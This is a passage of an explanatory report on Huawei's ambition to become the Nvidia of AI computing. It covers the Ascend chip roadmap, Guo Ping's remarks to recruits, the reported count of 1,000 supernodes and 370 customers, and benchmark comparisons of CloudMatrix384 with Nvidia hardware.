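# Huawei's aim to become the Nvidia of computing: customers, systems shipped and software in 2026

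## What Nvidia sells, and how Huawei came to make AI chips

Huawei is a Chinese technology company that Ren Zhengfei founded in 1987. It grew by selling telecommunications equipment, later sold phones in very large numbers, and has offered its own AI processors under the name Ascend since 2018. In September 2026 it published a talk in which Guo Ping, the chairman of its supervisory board, told newly hired graduates that Huawei's goal in computing is to become Nvidia. Nvidia is the American company whose hardware trains and runs most of the world's large AI models. Its data-centre revenue was $193.7 billion in its last full financial year, while Huawei's AI chips brought in perhaps $7.5 billion in 2025. Whether Huawei can close that gap depends on what this hardware does and what Nvidia sells besides chips.

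### Why AI needs so many chips

A large language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. A computer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the parameters. The computer predicts the next token in a huge body of text, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time somebody sends it a question.

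Inference has two stages, and Huawei now makes a separate version of its chip for each. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to fetch parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, grouped prefill with recommendation systems, which choose products or videos for users, because both require heavy computation. He grouped decode with training because both need fast memory and fast links between chips.

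Almost all of this work consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor is good at long, branching sequences of varied instructions, while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they began as chips for video games. Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs), and Chinese sources usually count them as "cards".

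Engineers rate an accelerator by its arithmetic operations per second. One PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS. The rating means little without the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. The table shows how each format stores 3.14159 (for FP8, in the more precise of its two common layouts) and how many terabytes (TB) of memory a model with one trillion parameters takes up.

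| Format | Bits per number | Nearest value to 3.14159 | Memory for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 3.140625 | 2 TB |
| FP8 | 8 | 3.25 | 1 TB |
| FP4 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 TB |

Shorter number formats speed up arithmetic as well as saving memory. Xu gave the Ascend 950's performance as 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. A manufacturer can therefore double a chip's headline figure by quoting it in FP4 instead of FP8, but this doesn't help a customer whose model needs the higher precision of FP8. Models generally tolerate low precision better in inference than in training.

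Training a large model on one chip, or even a hundred, would take too long. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. A model that uses all of its one trillion parameters on every token, and is trained on ten trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A single chip running at 1 PFLOPS would take about 1,900 years. Ten thousand such chips would take 69 days if they never had to wait, but in practice they often do. Engineers call the share of peak compute that goes into useful work model FLOPS utilisation, or MFU. At an MFU of 40%, the same job takes nearly six months.

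Much of the waiting comes from the links between chips. A trillion parameters in FP8 fill a terabyte, and training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone, but the training version of the Ascend 950 has 144 gigabytes. Engineers therefore split the model over many chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step. If the links are slow, the arithmetic units stand idle. Breakdowns also cause delays. Xu told reporters at a press round table in autumn 2026 that a single card failing or suddenly slowing can do enormous damage to a training run, according to a Chinese-language summary in *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026). Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, put the size of current models at around five trillion parameters.

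Huawei therefore builds large machines of two kinds, supernodes and clusters, which it sells in English as SuperPoDs and SuperClusters. A supernode is many servers linked so tightly that their chips share memory addresses and a programmer can treat them as one computer. A cluster joins many supernodes over a network to train or run one model. In its own definition, Huawei (2025) described physical machines that "learn, think, and reason as one", an advertising phrase whose technical content is the shared memory.

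### Nvidia's four products in one

Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, chiefly TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. Nvidia's best-known chip is the GPU, which it now sells alongside other chips. NVIDIA (2026) presented Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell generation, as a platform of six new chips, including a general-purpose processor and several networking chips.

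The second thing Nvidia sells is the networking that links its GPUs. NVLink connects GPUs within a rack at very high speed, and InfiniBand, an older technology, connects racks to one another. Networking has become a large business for Nvidia. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), networking revenue rose 142% in the year to January 2026, which Nvidia attributed to the NVLink equipment in its Blackwell systems. Huawei's engineers regard the hand-over from NVLink to InfiniBand as Nvidia's weak point, and much of their own design is meant to avoid it.

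Large customers mostly buy these parts as complete systems. The NVL72 is a rack that combines 72 GPUs with their processors and switches in one machine. The Rubin version had shipped by the time NVIDIA reported its results in November 2026. Because the rack includes the links, buyers have little reason to mix in other companies' accelerators.

Nvidia gives away CUDA, its programming platform, but CUDA officially supports only Nvidia's chips. Researchers have built their software on it for well over a decade. Huawei's Liao told the round table that the whole academic world had grown up with CUDA, and that Ascend's first obstacle was this existing software and people's habit of using it, more than the hardware. He added that the barrier had shrunk a good deal over the previous 18 months, though Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so.

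Nvidia makes its money from hardware, and its free software keeps customers on that hardware. Huawei has chosen much the same model. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said the company would earn its AI revenue from hardware, and promised to open most of the software. But Nvidia's customers have years of working programs that they would have to adapt before leaving, and Huawei cannot create an installed base like that simply by deciding to.

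The arrangement has been very profitable. In the financial year that ended on January 25, 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion. Its data-centre business brought in nine-tenths of that and grew by 68%. The company kept 71 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than twice what it was a year earlier. Export controls restrict what Nvidia may sell in China, and almost all of this revenue comes from elsewhere.

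### From the first Ascend chip to the 2025 roadmap

Huawei entered this market in 2018 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai, where by his own account Xu announced the company's AI strategy and its first AI chip, the Ascend 310. The larger Ascend 910, meant for training, followed in 2019. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Reportedly Ventures Into The Server GPU Market*, Huawei claimed 256 TFLOPS for it in FP16, twice the speed of Nvidia's V100. The V100 was by then two years old, so the comparison favoured Huawei somewhat. But TSMC made the Ascend 910 on a 7-nanometre process, against 12 nanometres for the V100, so in 2019 Huawei had the better manufacturing technology of the two companies.

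The US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and in 2020 it extended the rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. According to TechInsights' company profile *Huawei*, the sanctions cut the company off from advanced chip manufacturing, and its revenue fell sharply in 2021. The damage was most visible in phones. The effect on Ascend took longer to appear and has lasted longer. Huawei could still design a good accelerator, but it had to have it made on whatever process was available inside China. Xu told the 2026 round table that there was nothing wrong with Huawei's design of single chips, and that China's manufacturing processes were holding them back.

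Huawei's solution was to use more chips and connect them better, a natural idea for a company with three decades in networks. Xu has given two accounts of how this began. In the 2025 keynote, he said that research on UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for connecting processors and memory, began in 2019, and then explained that Huawei had decided to focus on combining chips because it had no access to advanced chipmaking processes. In 2026 he insisted that the research started before the sanctions, and dated Huawei's first supernode and cluster to 2019 as well. The first account emphasizes necessity and the second foresight, but both can be true, since Huawei lost access to TSMC a year after it was blacklisted. The strategy and the first chip certainly came before the sanctions. Only Xu's word supports the same claim about the links, and the 2019 date doesn't settle it because Huawei was blacklisted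 that year.

By 2024, the dependence on links was official strategy. Xu told that year's conference that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time, and that Huawei would meet demand with supernodes and clusters built using the processes it could get. Demand came suddenly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose weights anyone could download, in January 2025. Huawei's engineers worked until the end of April to get the Ascend 910B and 910C to run inference well enough for customers who wanted to use R1. In March 2025, Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3, a supernode of up to 384 Ascend 910C chips.

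All this time Huawei had published no schedule for its chips. On September 18, 2025, Xu ended what TechCentral.ie's *Huawei wants to challenge Nvidia with new Ascend AI chips* (2025) called years of silence by setting out a three-year roadmap. It covers the Ascend 950, 960 and 970 series through the end of 2028, with a new release each year and twice the compute each time. Customers deciding whether to rewrite their software for Ascend could now see what Huawei planned to sell two years later, and anyone could check whether it met its dates.

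### How large the AI business is inside Huawei

Huawei is a big company, and AI chips are still a small part of its business. Huawei (2026) reported 2025 revenue of 880.9 billion yuan (about $126 billion at the announcement's exchange rate) and a net profit of 68 billion yuan. Deccan Herald noted that this was its second-highest annual revenue, after 891 billion yuan in 2020. Growth has since picked up. Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026) reports revenue of 467.8 billion yuan for the first half of 2026.

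It is hard to establish how much of this comes from AI. When Huawei announced its 2025 results, it said that its computing business "continued to seize opportunities in AI", but gave no figure. TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%* lists 375 billion yuan for ICT infrastructure, the segment that includes telecoms equipment, and 344.5 billion for consumer devices, with smaller lines for digital power and cars but none for AI computing. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, put Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report. If the number is right, AI chips made up about 6% of Huawei's revenue, and Nvidia's data-centre business was about 26 times as large. The two figures may not cover the same things, since Nvidia's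 total includes networking and whole systems, so the ratio is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

Huawei spent more than Nvidia on research and development, at 192.3 billion yuan (about $27.5 billion) in 2025 against $18.5 billion in Nvidia's 2026 financial year. Huawei's total also covers phones, networks, cars and much else, and neither company's total shows how much goes into AI accelerators. Still, a shortage of research money is not the obvious explanation for the gap between them.

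### Who speaks for Huawei

Many of the figures come from Huawei itself, so it matters who gave them. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) is deputy chairman of the board and one of a small group of executives who take six-month turns as rotating chairman. He announced the 2018 AI strategy and the 2025 roadmap, and made most of the technical promises. David Wang, another rotating chairman, presented the next chips in September 2026. He is called David Wang in AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) and Wang Tao in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Liao Heng of HiSilicon speaks as an engineer, mostly about how the chips work together.

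Guo Ping, by contrast, sits on the supervisory board, which in a Chinese company oversees the directors and managers but does not run the business. He is therefore not responsible for any product or delivery date, though he is about as senior as a Huawei employee can be. In his remarks to the recruits, translated in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), he says he was probably the first person to join Huawei straight from university and that he once ran its supply chain.

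## Guo Ping's statement that Huawei aims to become Nvidia

Guo made the remark in a question-and-answer session with new employees. Huawei published the minutes in mid-September 2026 on its Xinsheng Community, a staff forum that it also uses to release documents to the public. *华为追赶英伟达* (梁, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the release date as September 14, while Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* gives September 15. Both dates fall just before Huawei Connect, where Wang presented the next chips on September 17. The minutes run to nearly 10,000 Chinese characters. Because Huawei decided what went into them, they are good evidence of what the company wants people to know about its strategy but weaker evidence of Guo's exact words.

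### An answer to a question about models

One recruit asked how Huawei regards building its own large models, and what its short-term and long-term goals are. Guo replied that Huawei concentrates on connectivity and computing, and that its businesses differ in how much they need their own model. He then made the statement that drew headlines, which CTB with Zhou Zhou translated as "For ICT business and the computing field, Huawei's goal is to become Nvidia." ICT, or information and communications technology, is Huawei's name for its telecoms and computing equipment. 杨 (2026) reprinted the Chinese text in *华为高管：虚心向苹果学习供应链，在计算领域目标是成为英伟达*. In it, Guo adds that Huawei's core strength is helping customers build excellent models, and that any model in the world should run efficiently on Ascend, on Kunpeng (Huawei's general-purpose processors) and on its supernodes and clusters.

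Guo brought up Nvidia to explain why one part of Huawei can do without its own model. In his answer, Nvidia represents a supplier whose hardware runs everybody else's models. Such a supplier can sell to every AI company, so it doesn't have to guess which one will win, but it does have to know what they need. According to 梁, Huawei had concluded internally that OpenAI and Nvidia worked together as closely as Microsoft and Intel once did, and that Huawei therefore had to keep up with Nvidia.

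Guo's answer on Apple supports reading his aim to become Nvidia as taking on Nvidia's role rather than overtaking it. When a recruit asked whether Huawei's phones might outsell Apple's, he said that Huawei does not set out to overtake any particular company, and that rank follows from having competitive products. His answer on models gives no date and no target for revenue or market share, so readers can't check it as a forecast, but they can check whether Huawei treats model builders the way a neutral supplier would.

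Guo also did not use the label "China's Nvidia", which the Chinese press applies to a group of younger companies. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX all went public between late 2025 and early 2026, and Enflame followed in September 2026. Some of them are more like Nvidia than Huawei is. Moore Threads' founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, and 梁 notes that Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren make their chips compatible with CUDA so that existing code will run. Huawei chose a more specialised design and its own software.

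In practice, the goal is a Chinese one for now, although Guo stated it without the national label and told the recruits that Huawei could offer a solid choice to China and the world. 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* quotes Xu as saying that Ascend falls far short of demand at home, so Huawei has no plan for a general expansion abroad and has supplied only very small amounts to a few countries. "Any model in the world" also has a limit, because the owners of closed American models decide where those models run. That leaves Huawei with the models that its Chinese customers build or can download.

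### Which businesses need their own model

Guo took a different view of phones and intelligent driving than of computing, saying it is best for Huawei to have its own models there. His reason was that most leading open models are only partly open, because their makers release the weights (the finished parameters) and little else. A company can run such a model at once, but training it further or fine-tuning it (adjusting it to a particular task) is harder without the data and methods used to make it. Guo added that open data arrives late. Phones and cars also produce data as people use them, which can improve the next version and so attract more users. Guo called this a data flywheel and counted it among Huawei's important opportunities. He knows the phone business from his past posts, which, according to 张 (2026) in *近万字座谈纪要，华为监事会主席郭平谈大模型、半导体等业务布局*, include chairman and president of Huawei's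 device company.

Guo argued that Huawei Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and software, needs its own AI model. Cloud services and AI are merging, he said, and a cloud company without a competitive model will stop being competitive. This is a much stronger requirement than the one for phones, and it fits awkwardly with the Nvidia comparison.

In 上海证券报's *华为高层内部万字长文*, Guo acknowledges that Huawei started early in large models but failed to take a leading position. Huawei presented the first models in its Pangu family in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He told the recruits not to be discouraged, because top technology companies in China and abroad had also spent enormous sums without notable results, while Anthropic, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek had broken through. That comparison is generous to Huawei, but it helps explain the strategy. If specialist companies are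 more likely to build the best models, a big hardware company may do better by equipping them. Two of the three in Guo's examples, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are Chinese companies that Huawei can sell to.

Guo's other concession was that China as a whole is relatively behind the United States in computing power, one of the three things he said AI depends on. He said China is roughly level in talent and has an advantage in data and its uses, because its industry covers almost every category. The concession is partly a sales argument, since Huawei sells computing power. It is also an admission about Huawei's own products, because Guo had just said that the company could represent the best China has to offer. Elsewhere in the session, he told the recruits that Huawei is really held back by its own capabilities, not the outside world. For chips, however, he blamed restrictions on advanced manufacturing.

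### "Catch up" or "narrow the gap"

Guo made one claim about a particular product, the Ascend 950, and the Chinese press reported it in two ways. He was answering a recruit who thought that advanced manufacturing, hardware and software designed together, and CUDA protected Nvidia from competitors, and who asked what Huawei had that compared. In *华为高层内部万字长文曝光*, a report for the business newspaper Yicai, 李 (2026) writes that Guo hopes to narrow the gap with competitors through innovation in chip architecture, but 杨 writes in a subheading that the 950 series may catch up with them.

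张, writing for the Beijing News, gives the full sentence, and 杨 quotes the same wording below the subheading. According to it, the Ascend 950 series, with its manufacturing process restricted, narrows the gap through architecture, and there is hope of catching up in future. The first half describes the present, while the hope of catching up has no date. Quoting only the second half turns it into a much bolder claim about a chip that Huawei is selling now.

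The second half cannot refer to the 950 as a single chip either. Better software can speed up a chip after its release, but its hardware stays the same while Nvidia brings out new generations. Guo's next remarks suggest that he was thinking of whole systems. He said that the customer's experience and whether the product solves the problem matter more than piling up specifications, and that Huawei gains its overall advantage from clusters and supernodes. Guo also pointed to the "tau law" of He Tingbo, a senior chip executive at Huawei, under which engineers seek gains by shortening delays where they cannot shrink the circuits any further.

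Guo cited Apple as a precedent. Its early processors did not use the leading manufacturing process, but their architecture and software gave users an excellent experience. The parallel is weaker than he suggested, because specifications matter much more to Huawei's customers than to Apple's. Phone buyers never see how many operations per second their phones perform, whereas every operation in training a large model uses electricity and adds to a wait of weeks.

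Guo cited the view of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that fast-moving AI technology may weaken CUDA's hold. Liao has since said in 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) that leading laboratories care less about CUDA than they did two years ago.

### Earning from hardware

Guo's view of models fits Huawei's plan to earn its AI revenue from hardware, because a company that sells hardware gains from every model that runs on its hardware, whoever trained the model.

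Huawei learned how profitable Nvidia's business is by buying from it. Before 2020, according to 梁, Huawei bought nearly all its chips from the United States and was at one time among Nvidia's largest customers in China. Its Atlas servers of that period cost 600,000 to 700,000 yuan each, of which Nvidia's cards accounted for 400,000, or around three-fifths. Few customers bought the servers at that price, and Huawei used most of them itself.

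A second lesson concerned software. Huawei wrote a layer on top of CUDA that pooled Nvidia's cards and divided work among them, and asked Nvidia for a licence, but Nvidia refused. 梁, drawing on Fang Xingdong's book *晟腾崛起*, explains that the request threatened Nvidia's hardware income and would have tied up its engineers. The first reason makes sense, because a customer who shares cards efficiently may need fewer of them. This is Huawei's side of the story, but it fits Nvidia's tight control over CUDA.

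Huawei took some time to accept that it should give its software away. Liang says the company came from telecoms and hardware and was used to closed products, and that its experts felt uneasy about opening their core software. Xu overruled them, first for MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building AI models, and later for CANN.

Limited chip supply weakens Huawei's strategy more than it does Nvidia's. Free software pays for itself when new users lead to new hardware sales, but Huawei already sells all the Ascend chips it can get. Xu said that how much Huawei can supply may matter more in future than how hard it pushes. Until supply grows, winning over more developers will lengthen the queue for chips without adding much revenue, though it may well pay off later.

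### Competing with one's own customers

Huawei competes with some of the companies it supplies with chips, because it also runs a cloud and trains models. Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) reports that at the September 2025 conference the division's chief executive, Zhang Ping'an, announced a computing service that runs on CloudMatrix384, a supernode of 384 Ascend cards, and said that later versions would have up to 8,192. Zhang also discussed Huawei's work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. Other Chinese cloud companies that buy Ascend hardware therefore compete with their supplier to rent out computing power, and laboratories that train on Ascend compete with Huawei's Pangu models.

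The shortage of chips makes this worse. Every supernode Huawei puts into its own cloud is one that another cloud company or a laboratory has to wait for, and in his answer on models, Guo didn't say how Huawei divides them. Helping a customer build an excellent model also means sending engineers to work on it, and they may learn a lot about how a competitor of Pangu designs and trains its models. Neither problem proves that Huawei has treated anyone unfairly, but both are reasons for a customer to be careful, and both would disappear if Huawei sold only hardware.

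Nvidia also trains models, under the name Nemotron, and rents out its systems through DGX Cloud, which it launched in 2023. Both are mainly ways to sell more GPUs. Nvidia releases Nemotron openly, and it placed much of DGX Cloud inside the data centres of large cloud companies that buy its chips. Huawei Cloud is a full cloud business that has to win its own customers, and on Guo's reasoning it needs a good enough model to do so. To behave like Nvidia, Huawei's computing business would have to work alongside another division of the company that has the opposite instructions.

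Google is a closer parallel to Huawei as a whole. It designs accelerators, rents them out through its cloud and trains its own models, yet Anthropic, a direct competitor in models, uses Google's chips on a large scale. Customers evidently accept the conflict of interest when they need the computing power, and they usually protect themselves by buying from several suppliers. That is harder in China, where export controls restrict Nvidia and the domestic alternatives to Huawei are much smaller. Huawei's customers therefore have less protection, and Huawei has less reason to reassure them.

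### What analysts make of the comparison

Analysts were debating whether Huawei could challenge Nvidia well before Guo spoke. Forrester's *Huawei Unveils AI Chip Roadmap To Challenge Nvidia’s Lead* quotes the firm's analyst Charlie Dai, who called the unveiling of Huawei's new technology "a significant milestone" for China's AI chip industry. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) describes a major change in how Huawei plans to compete, which it sums up as "different game, different rules". This is partly praise, but it is also a reason to doubt Guo's comparison, because it implies that Huawei is not trying to become like Nvidia.

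A colleague of Dai's was less impressed. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* found CANN promising but still at an early stage, and put the power consumption of CloudMatrix at 3.9 times that of Nvidia's GB200 system. That figure compares whole systems, and CloudMatrix has far more chips, so the difference per calculation is smaller. The extra power use is still a serious obstacle to selling outside China. The analyst thought customers could accept it in China, where electricity is cheap and plentiful, but less easily where energy is expensive.

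梁 took Guo's sentence as a starting point a week after the minutes came out, and concluded that Huawei is not Nvidia and cannot copy it. 梁 argues that Nvidia wins with the most advanced manufacturing, the strongest single card and CUDA, while Huawei has to rely on large systems, optical links and open software. This slightly overstates the contrast, because Nvidia also sells whole racks and a great deal of networking. The two companies' products are becoming more alike even though their chips are not. Unlike Nvidia, Huawei cannot choose between a better chip and a bigger system.

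Bernstein Research expects Huawei to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but 梁's harder objection is that such gains come mainly from the export controls that pushed Nvidia out. Nvidia's customers elsewhere can choose among several suppliers and mostly stay with Nvidia. 梁 proposes two tests for Huawei: whether moving software to CANN becomes easy enough that developers do it by choice, and whether million-card clusters perform well in real training. 梁 expects the answers to take another two or three years.

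## The count of 1,000 systems and 370 customers

Guo wants other companies' models to run on Huawei's hardware, so the number of customers is one measure of progress. According to *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026), David Wang said in his speech at Huawei Connect on September 17, 2026, that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes and that they had more than 370 customers. A year earlier, Xu had reported more than 300 systems and over 20 customers. The number of systems had roughly tripled, and the number of customers had grown about eighteenfold. All four figures come from Huawei alone.

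### Which systems Wang counted

Huawei's press text, in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), is more specific than 王's report. It applies the figure of 1,000 only to supernodes built with the Ascend 910C chip, and separately says that supernodes with the newer Ascend 950 are in commercial use at scale. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the same version in English. But in 钛媒体's *华为汪涛：昇腾超节点部署超过1000套，昇腾950超节点已规模商用* (2026), Wang speaks only of "Ascend supernodes", and Xinhua refers to the Ascend series. The narrower version is probably right, since Huawei published it in writing and listed the 950 systems separately. If the broader one is right, the 1,000 include some 950 systems, so fewer of them use the 910C.

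The figure of 370 customers appears in the speech but not in the press text. In the speech it referred to Ascend supernodes in general, so it may include buyers of 950-series systems, which the count of 1,000 excludes. Dividing 1,000 by 370 to get systems per customer could therefore be slightly misleading.

Reports also differ on what had happened to the systems. Wang said "deployed", some Chinese accounts of the 2025 figure said "delivered", and Xinhua described the 1,000 systems as "in commercial use at scale". A delivered system has reached the customer but may not be installed yet, and a deployed system is installed but may be little used. Commercial use should mean that the customer has finished testing the system and relies on it for real work. But Chinese reporters use these terms interchangeably. Huawei's count in July 2026 was more than 750 systems, which 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC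 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) described as in commercial use and 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026) described as deployed worldwide. It is safest to assume only that the systems have been installed.

The word "supernode" doesn't mean a particular size either. Wang's definition requires closely linked servers with shared memory addresses but sets no minimum number of chips, so two linked servers with eight chips each could meet it. He took it from a white paper that 38 organisations, led by Peng Cheng Laboratory and the Global Computing Consortium, had published in July, according to 智东西's *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (2026). China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) notes that almost every big vendor at the July AI conference in Shanghai showed supernodes, with varying numbers of cards. Huawei's own air-cooled supernode, the Atlas 850E, has at most 96 cards.

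Xu described the main 910C product, the Atlas 900 A3, as holding "up to" 384 chips, so a customer can evidently have fewer. The July count referred to "Ascend 384 supernodes", which suggests full systems, but the September press text used the less specific "910C supernodes". Huawei has not said how many of the 1,000 are full systems.

### Inside the Atlas 900 A3

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public description. The researchers work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers. CloudMatrix384 is the version of the Atlas 900 A3 that Huawei Cloud offers as a service.

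A full system fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips and four of Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processors. The other four racks hold only switches, which connect the servers over UnifiedBus. In an ordinary cluster, data moves much more slowly between servers than inside one. In this system, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower and the extra delay is less than a microsecond, which lets the 48 servers work as one computer.

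Each 910C consists of two identical dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, with eight stacks of memory. A full system has 384 of these packages, and therefore 768 dies. 张 (2026), in *深耕根技术 跃升智能化 华为重磅亮相2026世界智能产业博览会*, gives 800 TFLOPS for each chip and 307 PFLOPS for the whole system, which Xu rounded to 300. These must be 16-bit figures, because the efficiency results in Zuo and colleagues' paper imply about 1,500 TFLOPS for each chip in INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers. The 910C doesn't have hardware for FP8 or FP4.

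The table compares a full Atlas 900 A3 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the 72-GPU rack that Nvidia was selling when Huawei launched its system in March 2025. Nvidia's advertised figures are twice as high as those in the table because they assume the chip can skip many multiplications by zero.

| | Atlas 900 A3 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit compute | 307 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
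| 8-bit compute | about 580 PFLOPS (INT8) | 360 PFLOPS |
| 4-bit compute | no hardware support | 720 PFLOPS |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | 13.4 TB |

Huawei's system does 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic and has nearly four times the memory, but it needs more than five times as many accelerators. Each Nvidia chip is about three times as fast as each of Huawei's. IEEE ComSoc reports that Xu acknowledged in 2025 that single Ascend chips could not match Nvidia's, while calling Huawei's supernodes the most powerful in the world. Even the whole system's advantage depends on the number format. Customers whose models can run in FP4 get more arithmetic from Nvidia's one rack than from Huawei's sixteen. Nvidia has since introduced Rubin, which widens the difference.

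The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix uses 3.9 times as much power as the GB200 system and 2.3 times as much per operation. Forrester also gives the 3.9 ratio. An NVL72 of that generation draws around 130 kilowatts, so a full Atlas 900 A3 would need about 500. At a trade fair in Tianjin in May 2026, Huawei showed a cooling unit rated at 450 kilowatts next to the system and said that it suits the 910C supernode, which suggests a similar figure. A thousand full systems would draw about half a gigawatt.

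### What one system can do

Zuo and colleagues measured how fast the machine runs DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Such a model contains many smaller networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers used 256 of the machine's 384 chips. Six groups of 16 chips processed prompts, while the other 160 chips worked together to generate answers, with one expert on each of their 320 dies. This arrangement depends on fast links because tokens have to travel repeatedly between dies.

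With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second. The paper's summary gives a higher figure of 6,688, but that is a projection that assumes the work is divided perfectly evenly among the experts. When generating answers, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, and each user received about 20 tokens per second. This result also assumes that the software, which guesses one token ahead to save time, is right 70% of the time.

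Each chip was working on 96 requests at once, so the 160 chips together served about 15,000. Requiring a new token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50 limited each chip to eight requests at once and reduced its output to 538 tokens per second.

The paper compares these results with published ones for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The table gives tokens per second for each chip. DeepSeek published two sets of H800 figures, one from its daily service and one from a test.

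| Chip and source of result | Processing prompts | Generating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, with the open-source software SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's daily service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The Ascend chip was about 10% slower than the H100 at both tasks. That is a respectable result for a chip with a quarter less 8-bit compute, though the conditions differed somewhat and Huawei's engineers had tuned their own system carefully. Zuo and colleagues prefer to divide throughput by peak compute, which puts the Ascend ahead. This measure unfairly favors the Ascend for generating answers, where speed is usually limited by memory. The two chips have nearly the same memory speed, so the one with less compute scores better.

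The conversion to INT8 hardly reduced accuracy, with scores on 16 benchmarks staying within about two points of those from DeepSeek's own service. The results support the claim that a 910C supernode can serve a large model well. But the H100 dates from 2022, and the paper doesn't cover training or compare the supernode with the NVL72, which Nvidia was selling at the time and whose GPUs are a generation newer.

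### From 15 systems per customer to fewer than three

Huawei's figures give an average of about 15 systems per customer in September 2025 and 2.7 a year later. Over that year, the totals rose by roughly 700 systems and 350 customers, or two systems for each new customer. Two full systems contain 768 chips.

That is enough to run large models for many users or to adapt an existing one, but far too little to train a leading model from scratch. Huawei's press text calls a cluster of 100,000 cards standard equipment for that job, which would take about 260 full systems. All 1,000 systems would hold 384,000 chips, enough for just under four such clusters.

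The systems may be spread unevenly among customers. If each of the roughly 350 new customers has at least one system of its own, the first 20 customers have at most 650. If those 20 ordered nothing further, they still have 300. So about 20 customers hold between 30% and 65% of the systems Huawei has deployed, and their repeat orders could be anywhere from zero to 350 systems. Repeat orders would be the best sign that the early customers were satisfied, but the total doesn't separate them from first purchases.

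The pace of deployment is also hard to interpret. Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of Huawei's computing product line spoke only of "hundreds" of systems. The count rose from 300 to 750 in the ten months to mid-July, or 45 a month, and then from 750 to 1,000 in two months, or 125 a month. Huawei may have received more chips, or the July figure may have been out of date when Huawei released it. The change of label from "384" to "910C" may also have brought smaller machines into the count. At the full 384 chips each, the last 250 systems would have taken 96,000 chips.

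Huawei's list of customers now includes schools and hospitals, which also makes it doubtful that every system is full. The 160 chips in Zuo and colleagues' test answered about 15,000 requests at once, and few hospitals could use even a fraction of that. Some of these customers probably have smaller configurations or share a machine, so 384,000 chips is best treated as close to the maximum.

The same test shows why utilisation matters, because a chip reaches nearly 2,000 tokens per second only when 96 requests keep it busy. A supernode with a handful of users does a small part of that work but counts the same in Huawei's total as one that is busy all day. Huawei hasn't published utilisation figures or a price for these systems. Revenue would better indicate their size, because a small system would bring in less than a full one, but Huawei's accounts don't show it separately.

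### Who the customers are

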